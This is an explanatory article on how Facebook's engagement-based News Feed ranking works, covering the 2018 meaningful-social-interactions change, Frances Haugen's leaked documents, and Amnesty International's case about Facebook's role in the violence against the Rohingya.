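# Facebook's News Feed ranking: engagement optimization, Myanmar and the Facebook Files

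## How Facebook ranks posts and what it changed in 2018

Facebook's News Feed is the personalised list of posts that users see when they open the site or app. Facebook's owner, Meta, shortened the name to Feed in 2022. Software scores each post a user could see and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top, rather than showing posts in chronological order. Facebook calls this ranking. The score depends heavily on engagement, which means the recorded actions people take on posts, such as likes, emoji reactions, comments and reshares (passing on someone else's post).

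Critics and the company disagree about the effects of this ranking. Frances Haugen, a former product manager who leaked a large set of internal documents in 2021, says that ranking for engagement rewarded outrage and that Facebook knew it. Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, says it contributed to the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Meta says it did not create the divisions people blame it for. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's 2021 Wall Street Journal article on the ranking documents, quotes a written statement from the company's spokesman Andy Stone: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." Stone added that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

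### How a post gets its score

In early 2021, three Facebook managers described how News Feed ranks posts in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021). They wrote that the software starts with an inventory of more than a thousand posts for each user. These are the posts that the user's friends, groups and followed pages have made since the user last logged in, plus older ones that the user never scrolled down to. A post that the user has already seen returns to the inventory if friends have since started a conversation under it.

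The software next checks for problems such as misinformation, and then a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500 posts. Larger neural networks predict how likely the user is to like each remaining post, comment on it, share it and so on. They base these predictions on what Facebook calls signals, such as who wrote the post, how recent it is and how often the user has responded to that person before. The software combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by it. A final pass breaks up runs of similar posts, such as one video after another. Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, summarized the process in four elements: inventory, signals, predictions and score.

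The combining step is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will take a certain action on the post, and each w is the number of points Facebook assigns to that action. Social Media Today, a trade site, quoted the equation in this form from Facebook's engineers, whose version had extra subscripts that let the weights differ between people, posts and moments. Even with fixed weights, the ranking depends on the user. Someone who never comments has a comment probability close to zero, so a heavy weight on comments hardly changes their feed.

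People choose the weights applied to the probabilities that machine learning predicts. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan contrasts this with EdgeRank, the formula Facebook used around 2010, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). EdgeRank used no machine learning. Engineers wrote a rule for how much a user cared about the poster, set a weight for each type of item (photos above text, for instance) and lowered posts' scores as they aged. With learned predictions, engineers no longer have to guess that people like photos, but they have fewer settings to adjust when they dislike the outcome.

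Lada and colleagues give Facebook's aim as "long-term value" for the user, which none of the probabilities in the sum measures directly. Nobody can observe that value when the software chooses between two posts. Narayanan traces the reliance on engagement to this difficulty, since there is no good way to link one small ranking decision to its effects months later, whereas every post on the screen yields an immediate record of what the user did with it. Engagement is therefore a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that engineers build a system to maximize in place of what they want. To bring the ranking closer to its aim, Facebook also asks people in surveys whether a post was worth their time or an exchange with friends was meaningful, and it uses the answers in deciding how much each predicted action should count. Survey answers are closer to the aim than clicks are, but they are still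 a proxy and are much scarcer.

### The change of January 2018

On 11 January 2018, Mosseri (2018), then the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would now predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. Posts from friends and family would gain prominence relative to posts from publishers and businesses, and he warned publishers and businesses to expect less reach for their pages. Facebook would also continue to demote engagement bait, posts that goad people into commenting.

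The announced change relied on a new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), which was a weighted count of the interactions that posts prompted. Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares to rank posts, and a spokeswoman later told Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report of October 2021, that MSI was not a "sea change". The shift was clearer inside the company, where product managers had been working to show users relevant posts. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, now told them to aim for more interaction among friends and relatives instead.

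Zuckerberg said publicly that the change was for users' well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively watching video and reading articles was worse for people than interacting with one another, and he presented the change as a sacrifice because people would spend less time on Facebook. The documents that Hagey and Horwitz read contain a second reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people had been posting less about their own lives for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether. According to a data scientist's 2020 memo, the teams that studied the decline "never really figured out why" it happened, though they concluded that professionally made content, especially video, was part of the cause. At least one employee suspected that ranking itself contributed. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron,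 Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes the employee's internal presentation from May 2018. The employee granted that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off, but argued that a ranked feed also hides the posts of dull acquaintances, which removes a drawback of befriending them, and that people then share less about themselves with the larger audience.

If Facebook wanted its users to be better off, a count of comments was a loose proxy, since people comment for all sorts of reasons. If it wanted comments to stop falling, MSI was close to being the goal itself, and by that standard the change did well. Memos on tests from August 2018 record that the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved, while time spent on the platform dropped, as Zuckerberg had predicted. According to an internal note of November 2019, which Metz cites, MSI raised both revenue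 over 2018 and the time people spent looking at the feed. Time on the platform and time on the feed are different measures, so both accounts can be true, but the gains described in the 2019 note fit poorly with the talk of sacrifice.

The points themselves come from an internal note of December 2017.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
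| Reply to an invitation | 5 in Hagey and Horwitz |
| RSVP to an event | 30 in Hagey and Horwitz, 15 in Metz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for closeness, which was 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. To count as "significant," the text needed at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, though a reshare or message could qualify with a photo or video instead. The test didn't consider what the words meant, so an insult could qualify as easily as a condolence.

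Facebook's staff had a little over a month to find these numbers. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and learned that people cared more about who responded than how. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared. The staff also used experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments to predict how many more original posts people would write. The scale thus partly reflected how well each kind of response kept users posting, which had been the company's business worry in 2017. Facebook's spokeswoman said that the company ran three tests on subsets of users before the launch.

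Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a system for measuring the change's success. A team can try a new version of the feed on some users, add up the interactions that follow and see whether the total rises. Ranking has to rely on predictions because it happens before users interact with the posts, but it seems to have used the same point values as weights. Narayanan reconstructed the live formula from Facebook's public descriptions and the leaked documents. He concluded that it multiplied the predicted probability of each interaction by its weight, added the results and adjusted the sum for the user's closeness to the poster. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising the Washington Post's reading of the documents, mentions an employee who asked what "weighting Reactions 5x stronger than Likes" would do to News Feed. Narayanan calls his reconstruction a best understanding, and the live values may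 have differed from the metric's in places.

Narayanan also reads the closeness multiplier as a deliberate boost for friends and family that sacrifices some short-term engagement for longer-term satisfaction, which the software cannot measure. A system that purely maximized engagement would not need the multiplier, because if people respond more to their friends, its predictions will already reflect that.

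### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the chances of engagement are higher than real ones, since on most platforms a user engages with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts. Suppose the software is comparing a family photo with a quarrelsome post about politics, both from friends whose posts count at full value.

| Action | Points | Photo: chance | Photo: adds | Quarrel: chance | Quarrel: adds |
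|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reaction | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Long comment | 30 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| **Score** | | | **0.45** | | **0.90** |

The photo would draw about 225 responses from a thousand viewers and the quarrelsome post about 120, yet the quarrelsome post scores twice as high and appears first. Two thirds of its score comes from comments that 2% of viewers would write. The score also depends on how close the viewer is to the person posting. The quarrelsome post would score 0.45 if it came from a fellow group member, level with the photo, and 0.27 if it came from a stranger.

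A component called downstream MSI also gave a post points for the interactions that the software predicted would follow as users reshared it. Suppose the viewer has a 1% chance of resharing the quarrelsome post, and the reshare would reach 100 people, each adding the same 0.90 points. The expected gain is 0.01 × 100 × 0.90 = 0.90, which doubles the score to 1.80, before counting the points for the reshare itself. If the photo has a 0.1% chance of being reshared to the same number of people, at 0.45 points each, it gains 0.045. The quarrelsome post now scores more than three and a half times as high as the photo, up from twice as high, and most of the difference depends on people other than the user whose feed it is.

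Facebook has changed the weights several times since. In the spring of 2020 it removed the downstream component from the ranking of civic and health posts. According to Narayanan, it also cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 that year but kept the weight of comments high. Metz reports that the angry reaction, which had already been cut to 1.5 points, was due to fall to zero that October. In the example, if every reaction to the quarrelsome post were angry and long comments still earned 30 points, this last change would lower the post's score without reshares from 0.90 to 0.65, which is still higher than the photo's.

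### The feed in 2026

The current system has the same basic structure but many more components. Meta says on its transparency site that it uses over 100 prediction models, which draw on thousands of signals. The signals it lists include the user's device and location, how long the user looks at photos or reads comments, the user's past interactions with the person or page that posted, the post's topic and format, and how other users have responded to the post so far. The system now ranks a post lower if it predicts that the user will give it an angry reaction.

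Meta sorts the models into three groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable to the user. The top group includes predictions of how likely the user is to click, share, or "meaningfully interact" with the post, and how long they will spend on it. It also includes a prediction of how many more comments the post would get if the user commented on it or shared it, which is similar to downstream MSI. The second group includes a prediction of whether the user would find the post worth their time, which is the closest of these measures to what people would say they want.

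All of this applies to posts from friends, groups and pages that the user has chosen. After scoring them, the software mixes in recommended posts from accounts that the user does not follow. Meta does not disclose what share of the feed these make up. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the software picks them using models that help select "content you're most likely to engage with". A separate tab offers a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. Meta (2026) announced a settlement in August with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories, which still needed a court's approval. Under its terms, users under 18 would be able to make a feed without personalised recommendations their default, and parents would be able to require it.

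From 2021 Facebook tested giving less weight to the chance of a comment or share when ranking political posts. It reversed course in January 2025, and Meta's *Approach to political content* commits the company to treating such posts more like any others and allows it to recommend them from accounts that people do not follow. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) gives an idea of how large the effects of such decisions can be. Reactions to posts from 40 news organisations fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to a comparison set of non-news pages rose. After the reversal, reactions to news rose again, and low-quality sources gained the most. The data end in mid-February 2025, so they cover only the first weeks of the new policy, and they count reactions, which are only an indirect measure of what people saw.

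## Haugen's case that the ranking rewarded outrage

Most of what outsiders know about the effects of the 2018 change comes from documents Frances Haugen copied while working at Facebook. She had been a product manager since 2006, at Google, Yelp and Pinterest, mostly on search and recommendation systems. Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, told the US Senate that she joined Facebook in 2019 because someone close to her had become radicalized online. She was lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage. After the 2020 election, Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity, which had worked to keep the election safe, and she concluded that the company would not fix its problems without outside help.

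Haugen left Facebook in May 2021. Hao (2021), in *Frances Haugen says Facebook’s algorithms are dangerous. Here’s why*, reports that before leaving she searched Workplace, the company's internal social network, for research that would show Facebook had willfully left its problems alone. The Wall Street Journal based its Facebook Files series of September 2021 on what she found, and she revealed her identity on the television programme 60 Minutes on 3 October. She also gave the documents to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. According to Popular Science's *Curious about what’s in ‘The Facebook Papers’?*, 17 US news outlets and a consortium of European ones also received them. The wider coverage that began that October is known as the Facebook Papers.

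People who gather documents to prove a case tend to pick those that support it, and Facebook objected that the leaked research lacked context. Senator Ted Cruz said a Facebook witness had made this objection about the studies of teenagers a week before Haugen testified. Haugen conceded that she did not know what the company's other research contained, and outsiders cannot judge how typical her selection is unless Facebook publishes the rest. But the collection also includes material that favours the company, such as a 2018 presentation, described by Cameron and colleagues, in which an employee asked "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably".

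### The argument in the Senate

Haugen testified before a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021. She argued that posts which provoke an extreme reaction are more likely to get a click, a comment or a reshare, so a feed that ranks posts by those predicted actions will favour provocative posts, whether or not anyone at Facebook wants it to. She added that Facebook also ranks posts to get likes and comments for the people who wrote them, because people who receive likes and comments post more.

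Publishers and politicians notice what does well and produce more of it. Haugen said politicians were taking positions their constituents disliked because those positions spread on Facebook. She also said the software Facebook relied on to find harmful posts caught 3 to 5% of hate speech and would never catch more than 10 to 20%, and that the company had not extended its safety systems to most of the world's languages.

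Haugen said she did not think Facebook had ever set out to make a destructive platform. She thought the problem lasted for years because of how the company worked. Teams in its flat organisation tried to improve metrics, and the staff who worked on growth had little contact with the staff who worked on harms, so new growth projects regularly undid hard-won safety fixes. Several years of data suggested that MSI might be encouraging bad content, but she said such a metric was very hard to remove. She also thought the company was hurting its own prospects. Facebook withholds its safety protections from a small group of users for comparison, and she said these users see a more toxic feed and use Facebook less.

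As a remedy, she favoured chronological ranking, "ordering by time with a little bit of spam demotion". She doubted that offering this as an option would be enough, because she expected people to choose the more addictive feed. She also asked Congress to amend Section 230, the 1996 law under which US courts cannot treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Her amendment would remove this protection for a company's ranking decisions. She argued that companies have limited control over what people post but complete control over their algorithms. She predicted that Facebook would abandon engagement-based ranking if it were liable for the consequences.

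In her written statement, Haugen was more cautious about the law. She warned that changes to Section 230 would not be enough, and she put researchers' access to Facebook's data first. She also proposed a federal oversight body and small obstacles to sharing, such as making users open a link before they reshare it. She opposed breaking up the company because each part would still rank by engagement.

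Facebook rejected her claims and cited its spending on safety, BBC News (2021) reported. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* defended the 2018 change with Stone's point that partisan divisions predate Facebook and Zuckerberg's point about well-being. Haugen's charge was that the ranking amplifies division, meaning it gives divisive posts more exposure than a chronological feed would. The age of the divisions is a good argument against the claim that the ranking created them, but not against Haugen's charge, because a ranking can amplify old divisions as easily as new ones.

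### What Facebook's staff found

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, after the change meant to make the feed more meaningful, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen, Hagey and Horwitz report. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Facebook staffers fault own products* describes internal surveys in which users said that the feed since the change did not give them the kind of content they preferred. The surveys suggest that MSI did not match users' own judgment, but they do not show that outrage was the reason. The change also hurt publishers. Comscore, an online data firm, measured a 13% fall in BuzzFeed's traffic and a 46% fall in Breitbart's in the first half of 2018, so some users may have been dissatisfied simply because they wanted more articles and videos.

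Facebook's researchers also found a benefit, in that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. This supports the company's account of the change's purpose, but Hagey and Horwitz write that the effects of favoring reshares and comments outweighed this benefit.

Researchers who studied the posts themselves wrote in internal memos that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". This is a correlation, and people might reshare such posts just as eagerly without ranking. But if harmful posts are unusually common among reshares, a formula that awards points for reshares will tend to rank them higher. Haugen told the Senate that in some countries reshares made up 35% of everything people saw. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of deep reshares, which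 reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster.

In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about the ranking. His example was a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Posts about self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, and that the ranking also favoured junk science and gross images. He had a stake in the matter because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and was losing them, but the post he complained about had done very well for BuzzFeed. Facebook's data scientists cited his complaints in a memo on the "unhealthy side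 effects" of their approach on politics and news.

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote up similar complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had shifted from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties there spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post report in Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers also heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

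This evidence comes from interviews, and the 80% is a party's estimate of its own behaviour. Politicians have reason to blame an algorithm for a nasty campaign, but admitting to negativity makes a party look bad, and the parties described the same incentive that Peretti did. Counts of posts are harder to interpret. Constella Intelligence, a security firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in the fall of 2017, but the clashes themselves could account for much of that increase.

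In the United States, Republican leaders met Facebook executives in June 2018 to complain about how their posts were performing. But a later academic study found that total shares of local Republican parties' posts had doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties by the first half of 2019, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought the ranking change was a possible cause but could not confirm this without access to the algorithm.

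Backstrom, the Facebook vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, did not deny that people had learned to play the system. "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited," he told the Journal. He said the company had an integrity team, the staff responsible for limiting misinformation, hate and other harmful content, to find and reduce these problems. How the company treated that team's proposals is therefore an important part of the dispute.

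### The fixes Facebook tested

The team's experiments are better evidence of cause than surveys or interviews, because the team changed the ranking and measured the result. Early tests showed that false content spread less when Facebook reduced the role of downstream MSI, the points for interactions expected from later reshares. Facebook made this change in the spring of 2020, but only for civic and health posts. Its software had to recognise those posts, and Haugen said it missed so many that 80 to 90% of even the sensitive content kept its old ranking.

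In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg on a proposal for a wider change. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", she wrote in her notes. He was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Haugen told the Senate that he refused the change even in countries at risk of violence if it had any impact on MSI, which is a stricter condition than a "material" tradeoff. Hagey and Horwitz write that Facebook was already making changes in a few such countries. In both accounts, though, a fix that reduced misinformation could be rejected for lowering MSI, a metric the company had adopted as a means to better interactions.

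Haugen guessed that the reason was that Facebook tied employees' bonuses to MSI, though she told the senators this was only her own and the reporter Jeff Horwitz's interpretation. Facebook did not drop the idea altogether. A later internal post, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, sets out a month-long test in most of the countries it considered at highest risk, excluding the United States. One part of the test removed downstream MSI from reshares for all content. Other parts slowed posts that were moving quickly from one reshare to the next, or cut the distribution of deep reshares. The team wanted levers that did not require judging a post's content, because fact-checkers and classifiers (software that sorts posts by type) covered these countries poorly.

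Facebook took three years to reduce the weight of the angry reaction to zero, according to the documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). It counted every emoji reaction as five likes in 2017 and as four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news, and staff proposed valuing some reactions less than others. Managers rejected a worldwide version at the last minute because they did not want to distinguish between emotions. Staff were divided too. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on it.

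In 2020, after research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes. That September (October in Metz's account), it cut anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Data scientists then found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Merrill and Oremus don't say how large these effects were. The cut was also part of a wider change to the formula, which stopped counting single-character comments, so anger's lower weight may not explain all of the effects.

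The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Post's headline, arguing that "love" had far more influence on the ranking than "angry" because Facebook gave every emoji reaction the same five points and people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per emoji reaction and one per like, anger would have supplied about 2 billion points a week, compared with 55 billion from love and 63 billion from likes. Facebook never gave anger more weight than the other emoji reactions. But angry clicks fell disproportionately on the posts that the integrity team was trying to suppress, so they could still greatly affect how those posts ranked.

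Demoting bad posts did not always move them down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a few posts reached a billion. Facebook's usual penalty was to halve a post's score, so these posts stayed at the top of the feed even after they were demoted. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," an employee wrote.

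*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a more ambitious experiment, in which Facebook surveyed users on whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad and used it to demote them. Objectionable content became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote, meaning visits. They then tried a weaker demotion on a larger set of posts. This version left more of the objectionable content in place but did not reduce visits or time spent on Facebook, and the company approved it.

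Facebook's spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company never made a News Feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent. That may be true, but in its own summary the team gave the fall in visits as the reason for trying a different approach. Together with the angry reaction result, the experiment suggests that some fixes reduced usage and others did not, and that a drop in usage could be enough for the company to weaken a fix. A different design may avoid this trade-off. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic. It reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

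### An outside test on Twitter

Research outside Facebook supports the first step of Haugen's argument. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people are substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that mentioning opponents increases sharing much more than emotional language does. A ranking that predicts shares should therefore place these posts higher. People may also follow hostile accounts because they like them, in which case a chronological feed would show hostile posts too.

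Milli, Carroll and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), though they studied Twitter rather than Facebook. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. For each tweet, they reported what they thought its author was expressing, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

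The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expresses, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expresses, political tweets | +0.75 |
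| Anger the reader feels, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

This is the pattern Haugen described, and people's choices about whom to follow cannot alone explain it, because the chronological tweets came from accounts that the participants had chosen. The last two rows are relevant to whether engagement is a good proxy for what users want. Twitter had found in internal experiments that its ranking made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did. Yet users only slightly preferred the tweets it picked overall, and they liked its political picks less than the political tweets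 they would have seen in chronological order.

It is uncertain how far this applies to Facebook. Both companies ranked posts by predicted engagement, but Twitter's formula did not include MSI, and its users follow more strangers. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They gave their ratings straight after reading each tweet, so the study does not show whether the feelings lasted. A 2020 trial of a chronological feed on Facebook found no significant effect on how people felt about the two parties. Milli and colleagues point out that neither study measures the slower effect that the Polish party reported, in which the ranking changes what people write.

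They also tried an alternative, re-sorting each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was calmer mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The re-sorting could only use those twenty or so tweets, and Twitter had selected about half of them because it expected people to engage with them. With a larger pool, users might have picked civil tweets from people they disagree with.

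## Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya

Amnesty International and Rohingya survivors say that Facebook's algorithms contributed to mass killing in Myanmar. The harm they allege is much graver than the angrier feeds and nastier politics studied in Europe and the United States.

In 2011, as decades of military rule and censorship were ending, about 0.23% of Myanmar's population used the internet, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). By 2017 the share was 26%. Phones generally came with the Facebook app installed, and from July 2016 people could use a basic version without paying for data. Facebook had an estimated 10 million users there in 2016 and 20 million in 2018.

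On 25 August 2017, a Rohingya armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked security posts in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. Myanmar's army responded with a campaign against the whole Rohingya population of northern Rakhine. Soldiers killed thousands of people, committed rape and burned hundreds of villages, often with help from local vigilantes. More than 700,000 Rohingya, over 80% of those who had lived in northern Rakhine, fled to Bangladesh. UN News (2026) reports that nearly a million Rohingya are still refugees there.

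On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide in this campaign. It ordered Myanmar to compensate the Rohingya and let them return safely, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* by the IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026) reports that the court had never before condemned a state for genocide. Myanmar's presidential spokeswoman called the ruling unfair.

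The ruling settles Myanmar's responsibility but not Facebook's, since only states can be parties before the court. None of the findings and orders that the IIMM lists concerns Meta. LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech contributed to the genocidal acts. Hunt (2026), in *International Court*, describes testimony to the judges that the Rohingya had been "targeted for destruction" before the crackdown by hate campaigns run through fake Facebook accounts. The Gambia, which brought the case, drew on UN investigators' analysis to argue that the military had produced and spread this material, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). That argument concerns the military's use of Facebook and would hold even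 if Facebook had shown every post in chronological order.

### Amnesty's case against the algorithms

Amnesty International also claims that Facebook's own software promoted the hatred. Between February and June 2022, its researchers interviewed ten Rohingya activists and refugees and held twelve more interviews with former Meta staff, academics, lawyers and digital rights activists. They also studied the documents Haugen leaked, along with UN reports and press investigations.

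Amnesty judged Meta by international guidelines on business and human rights. Under these, a company contributes to a harm if it causes or facilitates the harm, or gives others an incentive to commit it, and its contribution is more than trivial. The assessment depends on how far the company raised the risk, whether it could have foreseen the harm and whether it did anything effective to prevent it. Amnesty concluded that Meta "substantially contributed" to what the Rohingya suffered. This is a weaker claim than saying the violence would not have happened without Facebook, but it is enough for Amnesty to argue that Meta owes the survivors a remedy.

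It claims that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content inciting violence against the Rohingya. It bases this on leaked documents describing how engagement-based ranking favours inflammatory posts in general, and on accounts from witnesses and UN investigators of a flood of anti-Rohingya posts in Myanmar. Together, this evidence makes it likely that the ranking gave such posts extra exposure, but doesn't show how much, since a chronological feed would also be full of hatred where it is that common.

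Amnesty acknowledges that most of the leaked documents date from after 2017. The UN fact-finding mission that investigated the violence did not examine Facebook's ranking. One of its three members, Chris Sidoti, told Amnesty that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked.

Some of Amnesty's evidence does come from Myanmar before or during the violence. After deadly riots in 2014, Facebook issued stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could post under hateful content. According to Matt Schissler, an academic then working in Yangon, the software counted the stickers as engagement and so made the hateful posts more visible. Amnesty takes this activist's account from a book on Facebook by two journalists, and no company data support it. But it fits what Facebook has disclosed about its formula, which counted responses regardless of what they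 meant.

An aid worker who lived in Myanmar in 2017 remembered that the angriest material rose to the top of the feed and that nobody calling for peace appeared in it. He thought that angry reactions drew the most engagement. His account is plausible, because Facebook counted an emoji reaction as five likes that year. But a user can't tell from a feed what a different ranking would have put at the top.

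The best-dated evidence concerns Facebook's payments to publishers. In 2016 Facebook introduced Instant Articles in Myanmar, a programme that hosted publishers' articles on Facebook and paid the publishers according to clicks and views. The digital rights researcher Victoire Rio found that in 2015, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar were legitimate news outlets. In 2017 only two were, and in 2018 none, as clickbait and fake news sites had replaced them. Rio told Amnesty that many of these sites spread stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques or having abnormal numbers of children, and that some of the people running them had no political motive. Like BuzzFeed and the Polish parties, they produced what drew a response, but Facebook also paid them for it. The website ranking does not show how much of the sites' content was about the Rohingya, so the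 evidence for that is Rio's own observation.

### The Wirathu video

Amnesty's most direct evidence of amplification is an internal Facebook document about a video of U Wirathu, a monk who was among the best-known preachers of hatred against Muslims. Facebook had supposedly banned him in 2018. After someone reported the video, Facebook's staff found that over 70% of its views had come from "chaining", in which the software automatically plays another video when one ends. "We are actively recommending divisive and inciting content," they wrote.

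The document is dated 12 November 2020, more than three years after the army's campaign began. It concerns automatic video suggestions, a separate system from the ranking of posts in the feed. Chaining was common in Myanmar, accounting for 53% of the time people there spent on video according to one part of the document and 40% according to another. Wirathu's video therefore seems to have depended on suggestions more than the average video did, but by less than the 70% figure alone suggests. The comparison is rough because the 70% figure counts views and the other two count time.

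The document is stronger evidence of what Facebook could do. The company responded to the finding by switching off video chaining in Myanmar. This was one of the emergency measures its staff called "break the glass", and Amnesty found no sign that Facebook had used anything similar there before the 2017 violence.

The 2018 change also cannot have been a cause, because Facebook adopted MSI in January 2018, after most of the refugees had fled. Facebook was removing downstream MSI from the ranking in Myanmar by spring 2020. Myanmar can therefore be evidence about ranking by engagement in general, but not about the formula that Haugen criticised.

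### The warnings and the remedy

Amnesty has much better evidence on whether Facebook could have foreseen the harm. Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a technology organisation in Myanmar, raised hate speech with a Facebook policy director in November 2012. Schissler described the dehumanizing posts to Facebook staff on a call in March 2014. That July, a false rumour that two Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook, and two people died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. The authorities blocked the site. In March 2015, Schissler gave a presentation at Facebook's headquarters. Over lunch, an employee asked him whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said it could.

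Two months later David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, told staff at headquarters that Facebook risked playing the part radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. He repeated the warning in January 2017. In June 2017 Rio told a visiting delegation that the system for reporting posts did not work. The activists mostly asked Facebook to find and remove dangerous posts. Madden said they did not name the ranking algorithms, although they understood that there was "a system to game" and told the company how quickly such posts spread. Facebook therefore had ample notice of the danger, but it is less clear whether anyone had identified the ranking as a cause.

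Amnesty wants Meta to compensate the survivors and to base ranking on personal profiles only for users who opt in. It also asks the company to fund a $1 million education project that refugees had requested for the camps in Bangladesh. The sum was about 0.002% of Meta's profits for 2021. Facebook refused the request in February of that year, saying that it "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities", although the refugees had asked for the money as a remedy rather than a donation.

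### Other causes

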